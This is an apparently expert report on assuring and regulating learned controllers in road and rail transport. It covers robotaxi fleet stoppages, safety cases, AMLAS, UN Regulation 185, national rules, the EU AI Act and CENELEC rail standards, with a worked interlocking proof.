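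Two cars that pass the same junction within seconds of each other should report the same state of the traffic light. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But cars with identical software can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. To catch shared mistakes, operators need to compare the cars' reports with an independent source, such as the power company's outage map or a different program running in open loop, like the rule-based one the Nashville team kept.

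**Request queues.** The operator should track the arrival rate of requests and the age of the oldest unanswered one. The average wait reacts too late to a surge because it includes requests that staff answered quickly beforehand. The operator should track the same two measures for the emergency services hotline. There was a warning on 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response, according to SFMTA, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor.

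In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An operator could test its backup by disconnecting the main remote operations centre during a drill.

A change in the rate of hard braking or close passes shows up much sooner than a change in the rate of crashes. A car's own logs record many near misses, but a car that fails to detect a cyclist will not log a close pass. Outside reports can fill that gap. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded over 100 problems with Waymo cars.

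Outside reports and vehicle logs each contain information the other lacks. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops, while the city identified only 42 incidents. But a car's log would not show that the vehicle stuck behind it was an ambulance.

An alert is useful only if staff know what to do next. The operator can decide in advance to stop accepting passengers at a certain backlog, keep cars out of the area at a higher one, and tell them to park outside the traffic lanes at a still higher one. It has to act early because the cars need to drive somewhere to park. Waymo appears to have acted early when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars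 still got stuck, but that is far fewer than in December. However, Waymo had a forecast of the storm, and an operator would get no such warning of a substation fire.

### Releasing updates and testing again

Operators can install an update on a few cars first, then on a tenth of the fleet, and so on, pausing at each stage to compare the new version with the old one. This helps them find faults while most cars are still running the old software. In the invented fleet of 100 cars, a fault that halts every car with the new version would stop ten cars at the 10% stage and leave 90 running.

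Gradual release tends to miss rare faults, and it mixes software versions on the road, which is hazardous for controllers that learned to coordinate. To find a fault that appears only in a power cut, the operator has to simulate a power cut. The simulation has to include the whole fleet, the limited remote staff and communication delays, because a test of one car at one dark signal would have passed before 20 December.

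The same caution should apply to commands and settings sent from a server. If the preliminary finding in Wuhan is right, the cars failed without new software. A simple guard on the server could block any command that would stop more than 2% of the fleet in live lanes, the illustrative limit in the fleet requirement. In a fleet of 400 cars, no single command could then stop more than eight in live lanes.

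Waymo's recall for flooded roads shows why engineers need to test a fix on more than the case that prompted it. A recall of this kind changes the software across the whole fleet, without the cars needing to visit a garage. SlashGear reports that Waymo issued the recall in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and that it temporarily suspended services while engineers worked on the problem. A test that only recreated that road would show very little, so engineers also need to vary the water depth, car speed, light and slope. They also need to check that the cars do not now stop at every puddle, which could block a street in heavy rain.

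The two cars stuck in San Francisco in November show that flooding remained a problem after the recall. They do not prove that the correction failed, because water can rise around a car that has stopped for another reason, and avoiding a flooded road is a different task from getting out of one. The operator should therefore compare the November logs with the predictions from its tests.

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones followed a similar course. In 2026 the company paused freeway rides across the US while it improved how its software handled these zones. Its cars later returned to the freeways and had new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California had ordered the cars off its freeways.

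## Getting approval on the road

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because companies need the state's permission to run driverless cars there. Officials who grant or withdraw this permission have to weigh proofs, simulation results, crash records and other evidence. Engineers organise this evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. New international rules for automated cars make the safety case the main document manufacturers must produce.

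### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "two learned cars collide in fewer than one in a million merges". Evidence is a result already obtained, such as 10,000 simulated merges without a collision. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. No good argument exists in this example, because 10,000 merges without a collision only show, by the rule of three, that the collision rate is below about one in 3,300. A reviewer who received only the simulation log might not notice this gap.

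The reviewer's job is to raise doubts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute distinguish three kinds:

- a rebutting doubt is a reason to think that the claim is false
- an undermining doubt is a reason to think that the evidence is wrong
- an undercutting doubt is a reason to think that the claim could be false even though the evidence is right

The developer can answer a doubt by adding evidence, narrowing the claim or changing the system. Some doubts will remain, and an honest developer lists them in the safety case.

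### A short safety case for the merge

Suppose a developer wants approval for cars that run version 7 of a learned merging policy on one ramp, in dry daylight. The top claim is that two such cars collide in fewer than one in a million merges. The developer has a proof that assumes position errors below half a metre and brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s². The argument therefore separates the merges that stay within these limits from those that don't:

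1. Within the limits, two cars with version 7 never collide. The evidence is the proof.
2. Cars exceed the limits in fewer than one merge in 10,000. The evidence is a field trial with 30,000 merges, none of which exceeded them.
3. When cars exceed the limits, fewer than one merge in 200 ends in a collision. The evidence is a set of simulations with larger errors and weaker brakes.

Together these give a collision rate below

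1/10,000 × 1/200 = 1 in 2 million

which supports the top claim with a factor of two to spare. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of the last two figures, the confidence in the product is only about 90%, since either figure could be wrong.

The developer also has a decision tree fitted to the policy, which suggests that version 7 decides who goes first mainly from the ramp car's speed. This gives the developer a reason to test version 7 with unusually slow ramp cars. The results can be used as evidence, although the tree itself doesn't change any of the numbers.

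| Evidence | What it supports here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No collisions within the limits | Whether real cars stay within them |
| Field trial | How often real cars exceed the limits | Anything much rarer than one in 10,000 merges |
| Simulation | How often a merge fails once cars exceed the limits | Failures that the simulator cannot produce |
| Explanation | The choice of further tests | The collision rate |

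A reviewer could still raise several doubts. A failure search might find a collision between two version 7 cars that a lorry hides from each other, which would rebut the proof's conclusion for the real ramp. The trial might have measured position errors by comparing two sensors with the same faulty calibration, which would undermine the figure of one in 10,000. Or the operator might have installed version 7.1 last week, in which case the evidence would all be correct but apply to a different policy.

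The multiplication is valid only if the simulated failures resemble real ones. If low sun blinds both cars at once but the simulator only ever degrades one car's sensors, the figure of one in 200 may be far too low.

The field trial is weak evidence for a claim about how two learned controllers interact, because they may seldom meet. If 5% of cars run version 7 and cars meet at random, both cars at a merge will run it in only one case in 400. To observe 30,000 such merges, the developer would have to watch 12 million. A trial can therefore produce plenty of data about position errors and brakes but very little about the interaction. Staged merges between pairs of test cars would help, although the surrounding traffic would be less natural.

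This argument also covers only collisions. Cars that stop at the end of the ramp (H-2) and waves of braking (H-3) need separate claims. The hazard analysis needs one too, because any hazard it misses will have no claim.

### AMLAS

The developer still has to justify the learned component, including how it was trained. The University of York published a method for this in 2021 called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the safety case.

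| Stage | What the developer has to show | For the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which safety requirements depend on the learned component | The policy affects the two-metre gap, but a braking guard stands behind it |
| Requirements | How they translate into properties that engineers can check | The car yields correctly despite position errors of up to half a metre |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The scenes include lorries, slow ramp cars and partners with older versions |
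| Learning | That the choice of model and training was sound | Reasons for the network, the reward and the training method |
| Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept out of development | The proof, and scenarios that the training team never saw |
| Deployment | That the model still works inside the real vehicle | Tests with real delays, and a log of every guard intervention |

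AMLAS is useful because it makes the developer connect each training decision to a hazard. But its third stage fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the method assumes a fixed dataset. A merging policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, and the data change as the other agents learn, so the developer has to apply the stage to the simulator and the training partners instead. York researchers published an adaptation for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, in 2025.

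AMLAS also starts from requirements already derived for the whole system. If the hazard analysis treated each car separately, a team can complete all six stages successfully without considering how two copies of the policy affect each other. SACE, York's companion method for whole systems, covers more of the operating context, and an analyst could use it to analyse the cars as a group.

### What the road standards ask for

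Four standards shape most safety cases for automated cars. They include documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and UL 4600, from the US standards body UL.

| Standard | What it asks for | Interaction between automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from failures in electronics and software, with a safety case | Designed around the single vehicle |
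| ISO 21448 | A search for situations that are dangerous although nothing has failed | Possible as part of the vehicle's surroundings |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, data, training, tests and monitoring for AI components, with an assurance argument | Only if the vehicle's requirements include it |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A complete safety case for a vehicle without a human driver, and an independent assessment | Partly, through prompts on networked data and shared causes of failure |

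None of the four contains a method for showing that a group of jointly trained controllers is safe. UL 4600 comes closest because it consists largely of lists of topics that a safety case must address or explicitly rule out, and a reviewer can use these lists to ask about a fleet. It leaves the developer to choose the tests and the acceptable level of risk. Another standard, IEEE 2846, covers what a safety model may assume about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It makes assumptions like those in the following-distance rule explicit but does not establish that they are true.

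*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the MISRA consortium, best known for its programming rules for cars, moves the top claim of the safety argument above the level of the vehicle. It treats automated transport as a service, with claims about the service and about the product over its whole life. The requirement that no more than 2% of the fleet may stand still at once would fit naturally in a claim about a citywide service.

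ISO 21448 aims to minimise the known and unknown unsafe situations without giving a number. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring progress with a coverage ratio:

r = N_sv / N_ODD

where N_sv is the number of different tests that ended safely and N_ODD is the number needed to cover the operational design domain. Suppose it takes 1,000 tests to cover every position and speed of one nearby car. Two nearby cars then need a million, so a developer who keeps running the same 1,000 tests sees r fall from 1 to 0.001. Even a ratio of 0.99 leaves open whether the missing 1% includes the dangerous cases.

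Software updates are another gap. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues considered it unresolved whether every update, major or minor, requires repeating all the tests. They rate formal proofs as the cheapest method to repeat and the best suited to certification, but with the least realistic models.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, Canada and China may turn into national law.

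Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. That many objections seem unlikely, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half the parties voted, all in favour.

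The two texts set few pass marks. A Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main requirements are:

- **Level of safety.** The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
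- **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority, or a designated assessor under the global technical regulation, reviews them, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.
- **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that their limits are understood. An authority may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.
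- **Reports.** The manufacturer reports critical events promptly, follows up within 30 days where required, and submits safety data every year.
- **No learning on the road.** The software may not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle.

The last two come from *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). A ban on learning in the vehicle keeps the policy on the road the same as the one in the safety case. The ban would probably exclude the graph-based collision-avoidance method, which adjusts its network during operation.

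"Competent and careful" is open to interpretation. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase. One might compare its car with a model of a reference driver, and another might list the behaviour expected of a good driver. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with different levels of safety, and the authority would have to detect the difference.

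These rules barely address fleets. The driving requirements that Sidley quotes, such as not causing a collision, apply to one vehicle at a time. The reportable events that Sandhu and colleagues list include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and operation outside the design domain. A car waiting at a traffic light that has lost power may not fall into any of these categories, so a stoppage like the one in San Francisco could produce few reports, depending on how authorities interpret them.

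Manufacturers must be able to shut down the automated driving system remotely and keep it off until someone restores authorisation. This helps when a defect is found, but it adds another command that could stop every car at once, so the safety case should cover its misuse.

The drafting group is working on a second phase, according to an index of UN working papers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One British paper suggests requirements for what a car does when remote help does not arrive. Japan has proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, because their failures are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. Another British paper lists requirements that have no matching assessment, so an authority may have to decide for itself how to check them.

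The European Commission presented research on warning signs that could supplement crash counts. On a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both indicators describe only one car and its neighbour, so neither would have revealed the growing request queue in San Francisco. Such monitoring is also not yet routine in Europe. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of deployed systems as "conceptual, not yet operational".

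In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as final validation of the technology. That is fair, because the rules give authorities the right to see the argument, which is an advance, but leave them to make most of the judgement about its quality.

### Britain, the United States and China

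The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme. Under the scheme, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a separate licence covers operators of vehicles with no responsible user on board. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame. As of 2025, the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots before that.

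The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is unusual because it concerns traffic as a whole. A fleet whose cars each drive well but together block ambulances could meet the first aim and work against the second. The second aim's effect will depend on how the principles turn it into something an assessor can check.

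The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, such as those for brakes and lights. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so it is hard to turn a flexible safety case into one. The firm thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

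The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can still investigate defects, oversee recalls and collect crash reports. In 2026, it sought to renew its crash reporting for automated vehicles with fewer requirements. On 31 July, it also opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the state rules with a federal framework. For now, states such as California largely hold the power to keep robotaxis off the road.

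China's most direct response to the Wuhan stoppage was to stop issuing robotaxi permits, though it later resumed. It also published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It requires, for example, that a level 3 car be able to change lanes on its way to a safe stop if the user fails to take over.

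China was already planning the new standard more than two months before the cars stopped in Wuhan. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate described the planned national rules to a UN working party in January and said they built on the UN draft but had more detailed provisions. The June draft that would require cars to cope with a weak connection addresses the stoppage more directly. But until the investigation's findings are published, nobody outside it can tell whether the new rules would have prevented the stoppage.

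### Signs beside the road

These rules cover vehicles, so none of them applies to the speed-limit signs near Nashville. The Tennessee Department of Transportation owns the signs, and its requirements and acceptance tests took the place of certification.

The process has the parts of a safety case, although under other names. The claims are the department's operating rules, such as steps of no more than 10 mph. The argument is that the mask and the guards prevent the policy from breaking those rules. The evidence is a month of recorded decisions on live data, followed by the acceptance test.

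This works well for signs because the stakes are lower than for a steering system and the authority can switch back to the old program. However, the authority both buys and approves the system, and its rules govern what the signs may display more than whether they protect drivers. A later study found that the policy missed warnings for 11.4% of slowdowns. Before accepting a system, an authority could require, for instance, that the signs warn of at least 90% of slowdowns as measured by independent cameras. The learned policy would have narrowly failed this requirement with the roadside radar and passed with camera data.

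### Where the EU AI Act places each system

The EU AI Act regulates AI by risk, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Learned controllers in transport fall under different parts of the Act depending on where they are installed.

| System | Place in the Act | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in road traffic management | Listed as high-risk in Annex III | The Act's own duties, from 2 December 2027 |
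| Driving software in a car or robotaxi | Left to EU vehicle law through Annex I, Section B | Vehicle approval rules |
| AI in train equipment or signalling under the EU's rail interoperability law | Left to that law through the same section | Rail approval rules |
| Rail traffic planner | Not in the Annex III list, which names road traffic but not rail traffic | Rail law, where the planner falls under it |

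The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, which the Act regulates more directly than cars. For cars and trains, the Act requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new technical rules, rather than imposing the full set of duties on either date.

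The European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a safety management system, validation of the simulation tools, and documentation showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. An automated car in Europe therefore faces much the same scrutiny as it would under the UN regulation, even though most of the AI Act doesn't apply to it.

Speed-limit signs like those in Nashville would be a borderline case. The Act covers "safety components" in road traffic management, which its introductory text describes as systems that protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that warns drivers of a queue fits this description fairly well, but one that only shortens journeys may not, and many signs do both. A developer that decides its controller falls outside the category should write down why.

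If the signs count as high-risk, the developer must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show adequate accuracy. It must also make the system transparent enough for the road authority to interpret its output and use it properly. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it expressly excludes the category that contains road traffic. A driver fined for speeding under a learned limit could not use this right to demand the reasons for the limit.

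The developer can meet its duty to the road authority without explaining every weight in the network. For a sign, a readable decision tree with its measured fidelity might be enough, or a log showing the speeds and the guard behind each limit. The UN rules likewise focus on records of what the vehicle did. Japan's proposal shows that requirements for opaque end-to-end systems are still under discussion.

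### Is the developer's own safety case enough?

Developers have good reasons to write the safety case themselves. They know the system better than anyone else, and no fixed list of tests could cover every situation an automated car may meet. Developers also have an incentive to train the system for a standard test. With a safety case, they can use a proof for one hazard and a trial for another, and an outsider can examine the reasoning.

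Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) recommends that analysts be made to search for ways the system could be unsafe.

The British Nimrod aircraft is the standard example of a failed safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, with over 40% of the hazards still open, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had also failed to examine the work properly, so having an independent adviser is not sufficient protection.

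In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's early report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid penalties over the omission. An authority that depends on the developer for its evidence may learn about a dangerous fallback manoeuvre late or not at all.

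Outside scrutiny of safety cases varies widely. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an approval authority has to review the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. UL 4600 calls for an assessor independent of the development team. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a road-traffic safety component can carry out the conformity assessment itself. US federal law does not require a safety case.

A safety case written and judged by the same company is weak evidence, as critics argue. The remedy is better review, because fixed tests alone would miss most of the hazards described here. Reviewers need the raw logs, the right to choose scenarios the developer has not seen, and enough time and expertise to use both. It would also help to pay some reviewers for finding faults, as companies already do with security researchers.

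Interaction between different companies' cars is the one part that no developer can cover alone. Two robotaxi companies might each have a sound safety case based on traffic with human drivers. But if one company's cars have learned to yield on the ramp and the other's to yield on the motorway, a ramp car from the first and a motorway car from the second will both slow down and neither will go. Neither company could have found this problem without the other's policy. An authority could require both to submit their policies to an independent laboratory, which would run them in the same simulator without revealing either to the competitor.

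## Getting approval on the railway

Railway companies needed safety cases and independent assessors long before anyone proposed learned controllers. In the European Union, a company that changes the railway has to follow the common safety method for risk assessment, a regulation from 2013 that covers new technology as well as new operating rules. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor and reverse it.
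2. If the change is significant, the company lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable.
3. An independent assessment body examines this work and writes a report.
4. The company declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards. If the change also needs an authorisation, the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority takes the report into account.

To show that a risk is acceptable, the company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Since 2015 the method has included numerical targets for technical functions. A failure that could directly kill many people may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ times per hour for a failure that would typically affect only a few people and kill at least one.

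All three routes are difficult for a learned controller that makes safety decisions. The recognised software standard advises against machine learning. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical, so there is little to compare the controller with. An explicit estimate based on testing alone would require three billion failure-free hours to meet the stricter target, by the rule of three.

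### The three standards and the assessor

Three standards from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, set out most of the evidence needed for approval. EN 50126 covers a railway system from concept to disposal. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety cases, and EN 50716 covers software.

EN 50129 separates generic safety cases from specific ones. A manufacturer can have an interlocking product assessed once and then add a shorter case for each station's track layout. This would work less well for a neural network that engineers retrain for every region, because each training run produces a different policy. The generic case could then cover the training method and any safety guard, but little of the policy itself.

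The draft of the new edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), defines independence as not being involved in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity. The assessor judges whether the product meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose. For software, EN 50716 highly recommends an independent assessment from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but makes no such recommendation for basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. A company that classifies its dispatching program as basic integrity may therefore never have to show the software to an outsider, so the classification should be checked carefully.

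### AI in the old and new software standards

EN 50128, the 2011 predecessor of EN 50716, rated "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. This entry covered software that responds flexibly to its own faults, which is quite different from a neural network that drives a train. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), the general industrial standard IEC 61508 was slightly more lenient, advising against AI only above SIL 1.

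CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), published as EN 50716, widens the entry to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and keeps the rating. For basic integrity, it makes no recommendation for or against. ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), the Slovak edition of EN 50716, sets 30 October 2026 as the date on which Slovakia withdraws the old standard, EN 50128.

A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after recording the reasons in the quality assurance plan. But EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor has to accept if the developer has applied them correctly. For any other combination, the assessor may accept the developer's justification but does not have to. The assessment of a learned controller is therefore less predictable, because it depends much more on the assessor's judgement.

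The same table recommends "safety bag" techniques at all four levels. A safety bag is a safety guard that runs independently of the main program, so the standard already allows for the guard, even though it discourages the learned component.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment of April 2026, adds guidance on AI without changing the ratings. The committee considers standards for verifying AI too immature to justify looser rules. The draft clarifies that the table applies to software running in service, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. Engineers could therefore use a language model to draft interlocking rules or test cases, provided the tool and its output pass the usual checks. The consultation closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

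### How engineers prove an interlocking

Take a junction where tracks A and B join at a set of points. Route A needs the points set one way and route B the other, so the interlocking must never reserve both routes at once. Let *A* mean that the interlocking has reserved route A, and *B* the same for route B. Several times a second, the program calculates new values from the old ones:

new A = (A and not release_A) or (ask_A and not B)

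new B = (B and not release_B) or (ask_B and not A)

In words, the program keeps a route reserved until the train has cleared it, and grants a new request only if the other route is free. The safety property is

not (A and B)

Engineers prove the property by induction. It holds at the start, when neither route is reserved. They then use a tool called a solver to find any case in which the property holds now but fails in the next cycle. Two reservations and four inputs give 64 combinations, and the property holds now in 48 of them. It fails in the next cycle in four of those, where both routes are free, both requests arrive in the same cycle, and the program grants both. This is the same fault as two cars both going at a merge, and tests with one request at a time would never reveal it.

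The repair is a rule for breaking ties:

new B = (B and not release_B) or (ask_B and not A **and not ask_A**)

Now the solver finds no counterexample, so by induction the property holds however long the interlocking runs.

A real interlocking must satisfy many more properties. For example, a signal may turn green only if the track ahead is clear and the points are in the right position, and points must not move under a train. Engineers write each property once in general form, such as "for every route and every section on it, a green signal implies that the section is clear". A program then fills in the routes and sections from a description of the station.

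An interlocking with 1,000 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, but solvers don't have to list them one by one. Solvers can return false alarms, which start from a state that could never occur. Engineers rule out such states by proving extra properties.

Seisenberger and colleagues trace formal proofs of interlockings back to Dutch stations in 1995 and say that newer methods work well on modern industrial systems. But few railways use them routinely, because the tools require expertise that most signalling engineers lack. The best-known figures on the scale of such work come from related software, the automatic train control of Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998. Its engineers wrote about 115,000 lines in a formal language called B, from which they produced 86,000 lines of program code. They had to prove about 27,800 statements, and a computer proved over 90% of these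 without help. The engineers reported finding no errors in the proved software during later tests.

Even a complete proof depends on the station data. If the drawing omits a crossing, the proof doesn't show that the real station is safe. Assessors therefore also want evidence that the data match the track and that the equipment detecting trains works.

### Why a neural network does not fit this process

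At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a learned controller would have to match conventional software on more than its failure rate.

| What EN 50716 asks for | Interlocking program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing each requirement to the software | Each rule serves a stated requirement | No weight corresponds to a requirement |
| Measured test coverage of the code | Tests exercise every branch | One run can execute nearly every line |
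| Formal proof or static analysis | A solver checks the rules | Possible for small networks with few inputs |
| Impact analysis of each change | Engineers can find the affected rules | Retraining can change any output |

Code coverage is an example of the mismatch. A network's program code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a single test may run almost all of it. Testers can then reach high coverage while learning almost nothing about how the network behaves, because its behaviour depends on the weights.

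CENELEC lists four problems that it does not yet consider solvable with confidence:

- making sure that the training data are complete enough
- verifying the trained software
- checking that the network has learned the right function
- coping with tiny input changes that alter the answer

CENELEC's second point, that nobody can analyse the structure of trained software, goes too far. The proofs for aircraft collision avoidance covered every input within a stated range for small networks. However, those networks had only a few inputs, and people had first written down exactly what the networks must not do.

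The effort would also be pointless for an interlocking. CENELEC notes that machine learning is useful where truth tables and logic cannot fully express the requirements. An interlocking's requirements fit into a few kinds of logical rule, so a network trained on them could at best match the conventional program.

The usual accuracy targets for AI models also fall far short of what SIL 4 requires. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put these targets at 80% to 99%. A network that makes one decision a second and is wrong 1% of the time makes 36 errors an hour. Most of these errors might be harmless or brief, but SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

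### Rail uses by safety function

How much of this applies depends on what the learned component controls. The table starts with the uses that are easiest to approve.

| Use | What an error could cause | Status in 2026 | Evidence an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a dispatcher | Delay | Research on MARL at Deutsche Bahn | A risk analysis showing that the advice needs no SIL |
| Automatic dispatching above the interlocking | Delay or deadlock | Simulation, as with the German planner | Proof that the planner cannot bypass or overload the interlocking |
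| Obstacle detection on a driverless train | Collision with a person, vehicle or fallen tree | Research and supervised trials | Representative tests, a safety trial and a justified failure rate |
| Control of trains running close together | Collision between trains | Moving block in service on metros with conventional software; virtual coupling in research | Proofs about braking and radio communication, and an explicit risk estimate |
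| Interlocking | Collision or derailment | In service with conventional logic | The full SIL 4 process, with a formal proof or static analysis |

#### Dispatching

Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*, write that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a person can always overrule them. Braband works for Siemens and Schäbe is an assessor at TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Their condition is harder to meet when a system makes many proposals in a short time. A dispatcher can check one proposal an hour, but will probably accept most of them unread if 50 arrive in ten minutes.

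The interlocking must also be able to block the planner's commands. In February 2016, two passenger trains collided on a single-track line near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, and 12 people died. A dispatcher distracted by a game on his phone had used a special signal that let trains proceed without the interlocking's normal protection. Railways need such overrides when equipment fails, but a learned dispatcher with access to them would perform a safety function, even if its designers did not classify it that way. An assessor should therefore look for a technical barrier between the planner and every override, and ask who takes over when the interlocking is out of order.

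#### Obstacle detection

Driverless metros already run on closed lines. On ordinary lines, people, animals and vehicles can get onto the track, and Klein and Zeller's *safe.trAIn* considers conventional automation alone insufficient there. Obstacle detection is therefore the most serious candidate for machine learning in a rail safety function, since it relies on camera images.

Braband and Schäbe set out the minimum evidence for an AI function that makes safety decisions on its own:

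- The training and test data represent the place of use, and the test data played no part in training.
- The developer has validated the function inside the system where it will run, and has completed a safety trial.
- The software, and where relevant the tools used to make it, meet the required SIL.
- The developer has demonstrated the failure rate, by testing for a low SIL or with an analytical model for a higher one.
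- The operating environment does not change.

An example shows why testing suffices only for low levels. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and may fail to detect one at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. It may then miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. To show this, by the rule of three, the developer needs 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 30 million hours of driving, or more than three years of non-stop running for 1,000 trains. Staged encounters with dummies are much quicker, but the developer then has to show that the dummies represent people in rain, at dusk and half hidden by a mast.

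The last condition on the list is hard to meet for a group of learned controllers, because updating some of them changes the environment that the others operate in.

Braband and Schäbe also ask whether a railway may put into service a system known to fail on certain inputs. They conclude that railways will probably have to tolerate some errors within an agreed hazard rate. This is reasonable only if the inputs that cause errors are rare and stay rare. For example, if the network fails to detect people in orange clothing, the hazard rate could exceed the agreed limit when a track crew is on the line.

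Trials so far have had people on board. By mid-2025, a German test train had completed an automated round trip on the public line between Northeim and Bodenfelde, with a safety driver and technicians watching. Another German project, AutomatedTrain, was equipping two prototype trains in October 2025 for driverless runs between the depot and the platform.

#### Moving block and virtual coupling

With moving block, each train must always be able to stop before the current position of the train ahead's rear, as if that train could stop instantly. Virtual coupling would let trains run closer together by exchanging speeds and braking commands by radio. This relies on the train ahead needing some distance to stop, as the following-distance rule for cars does.

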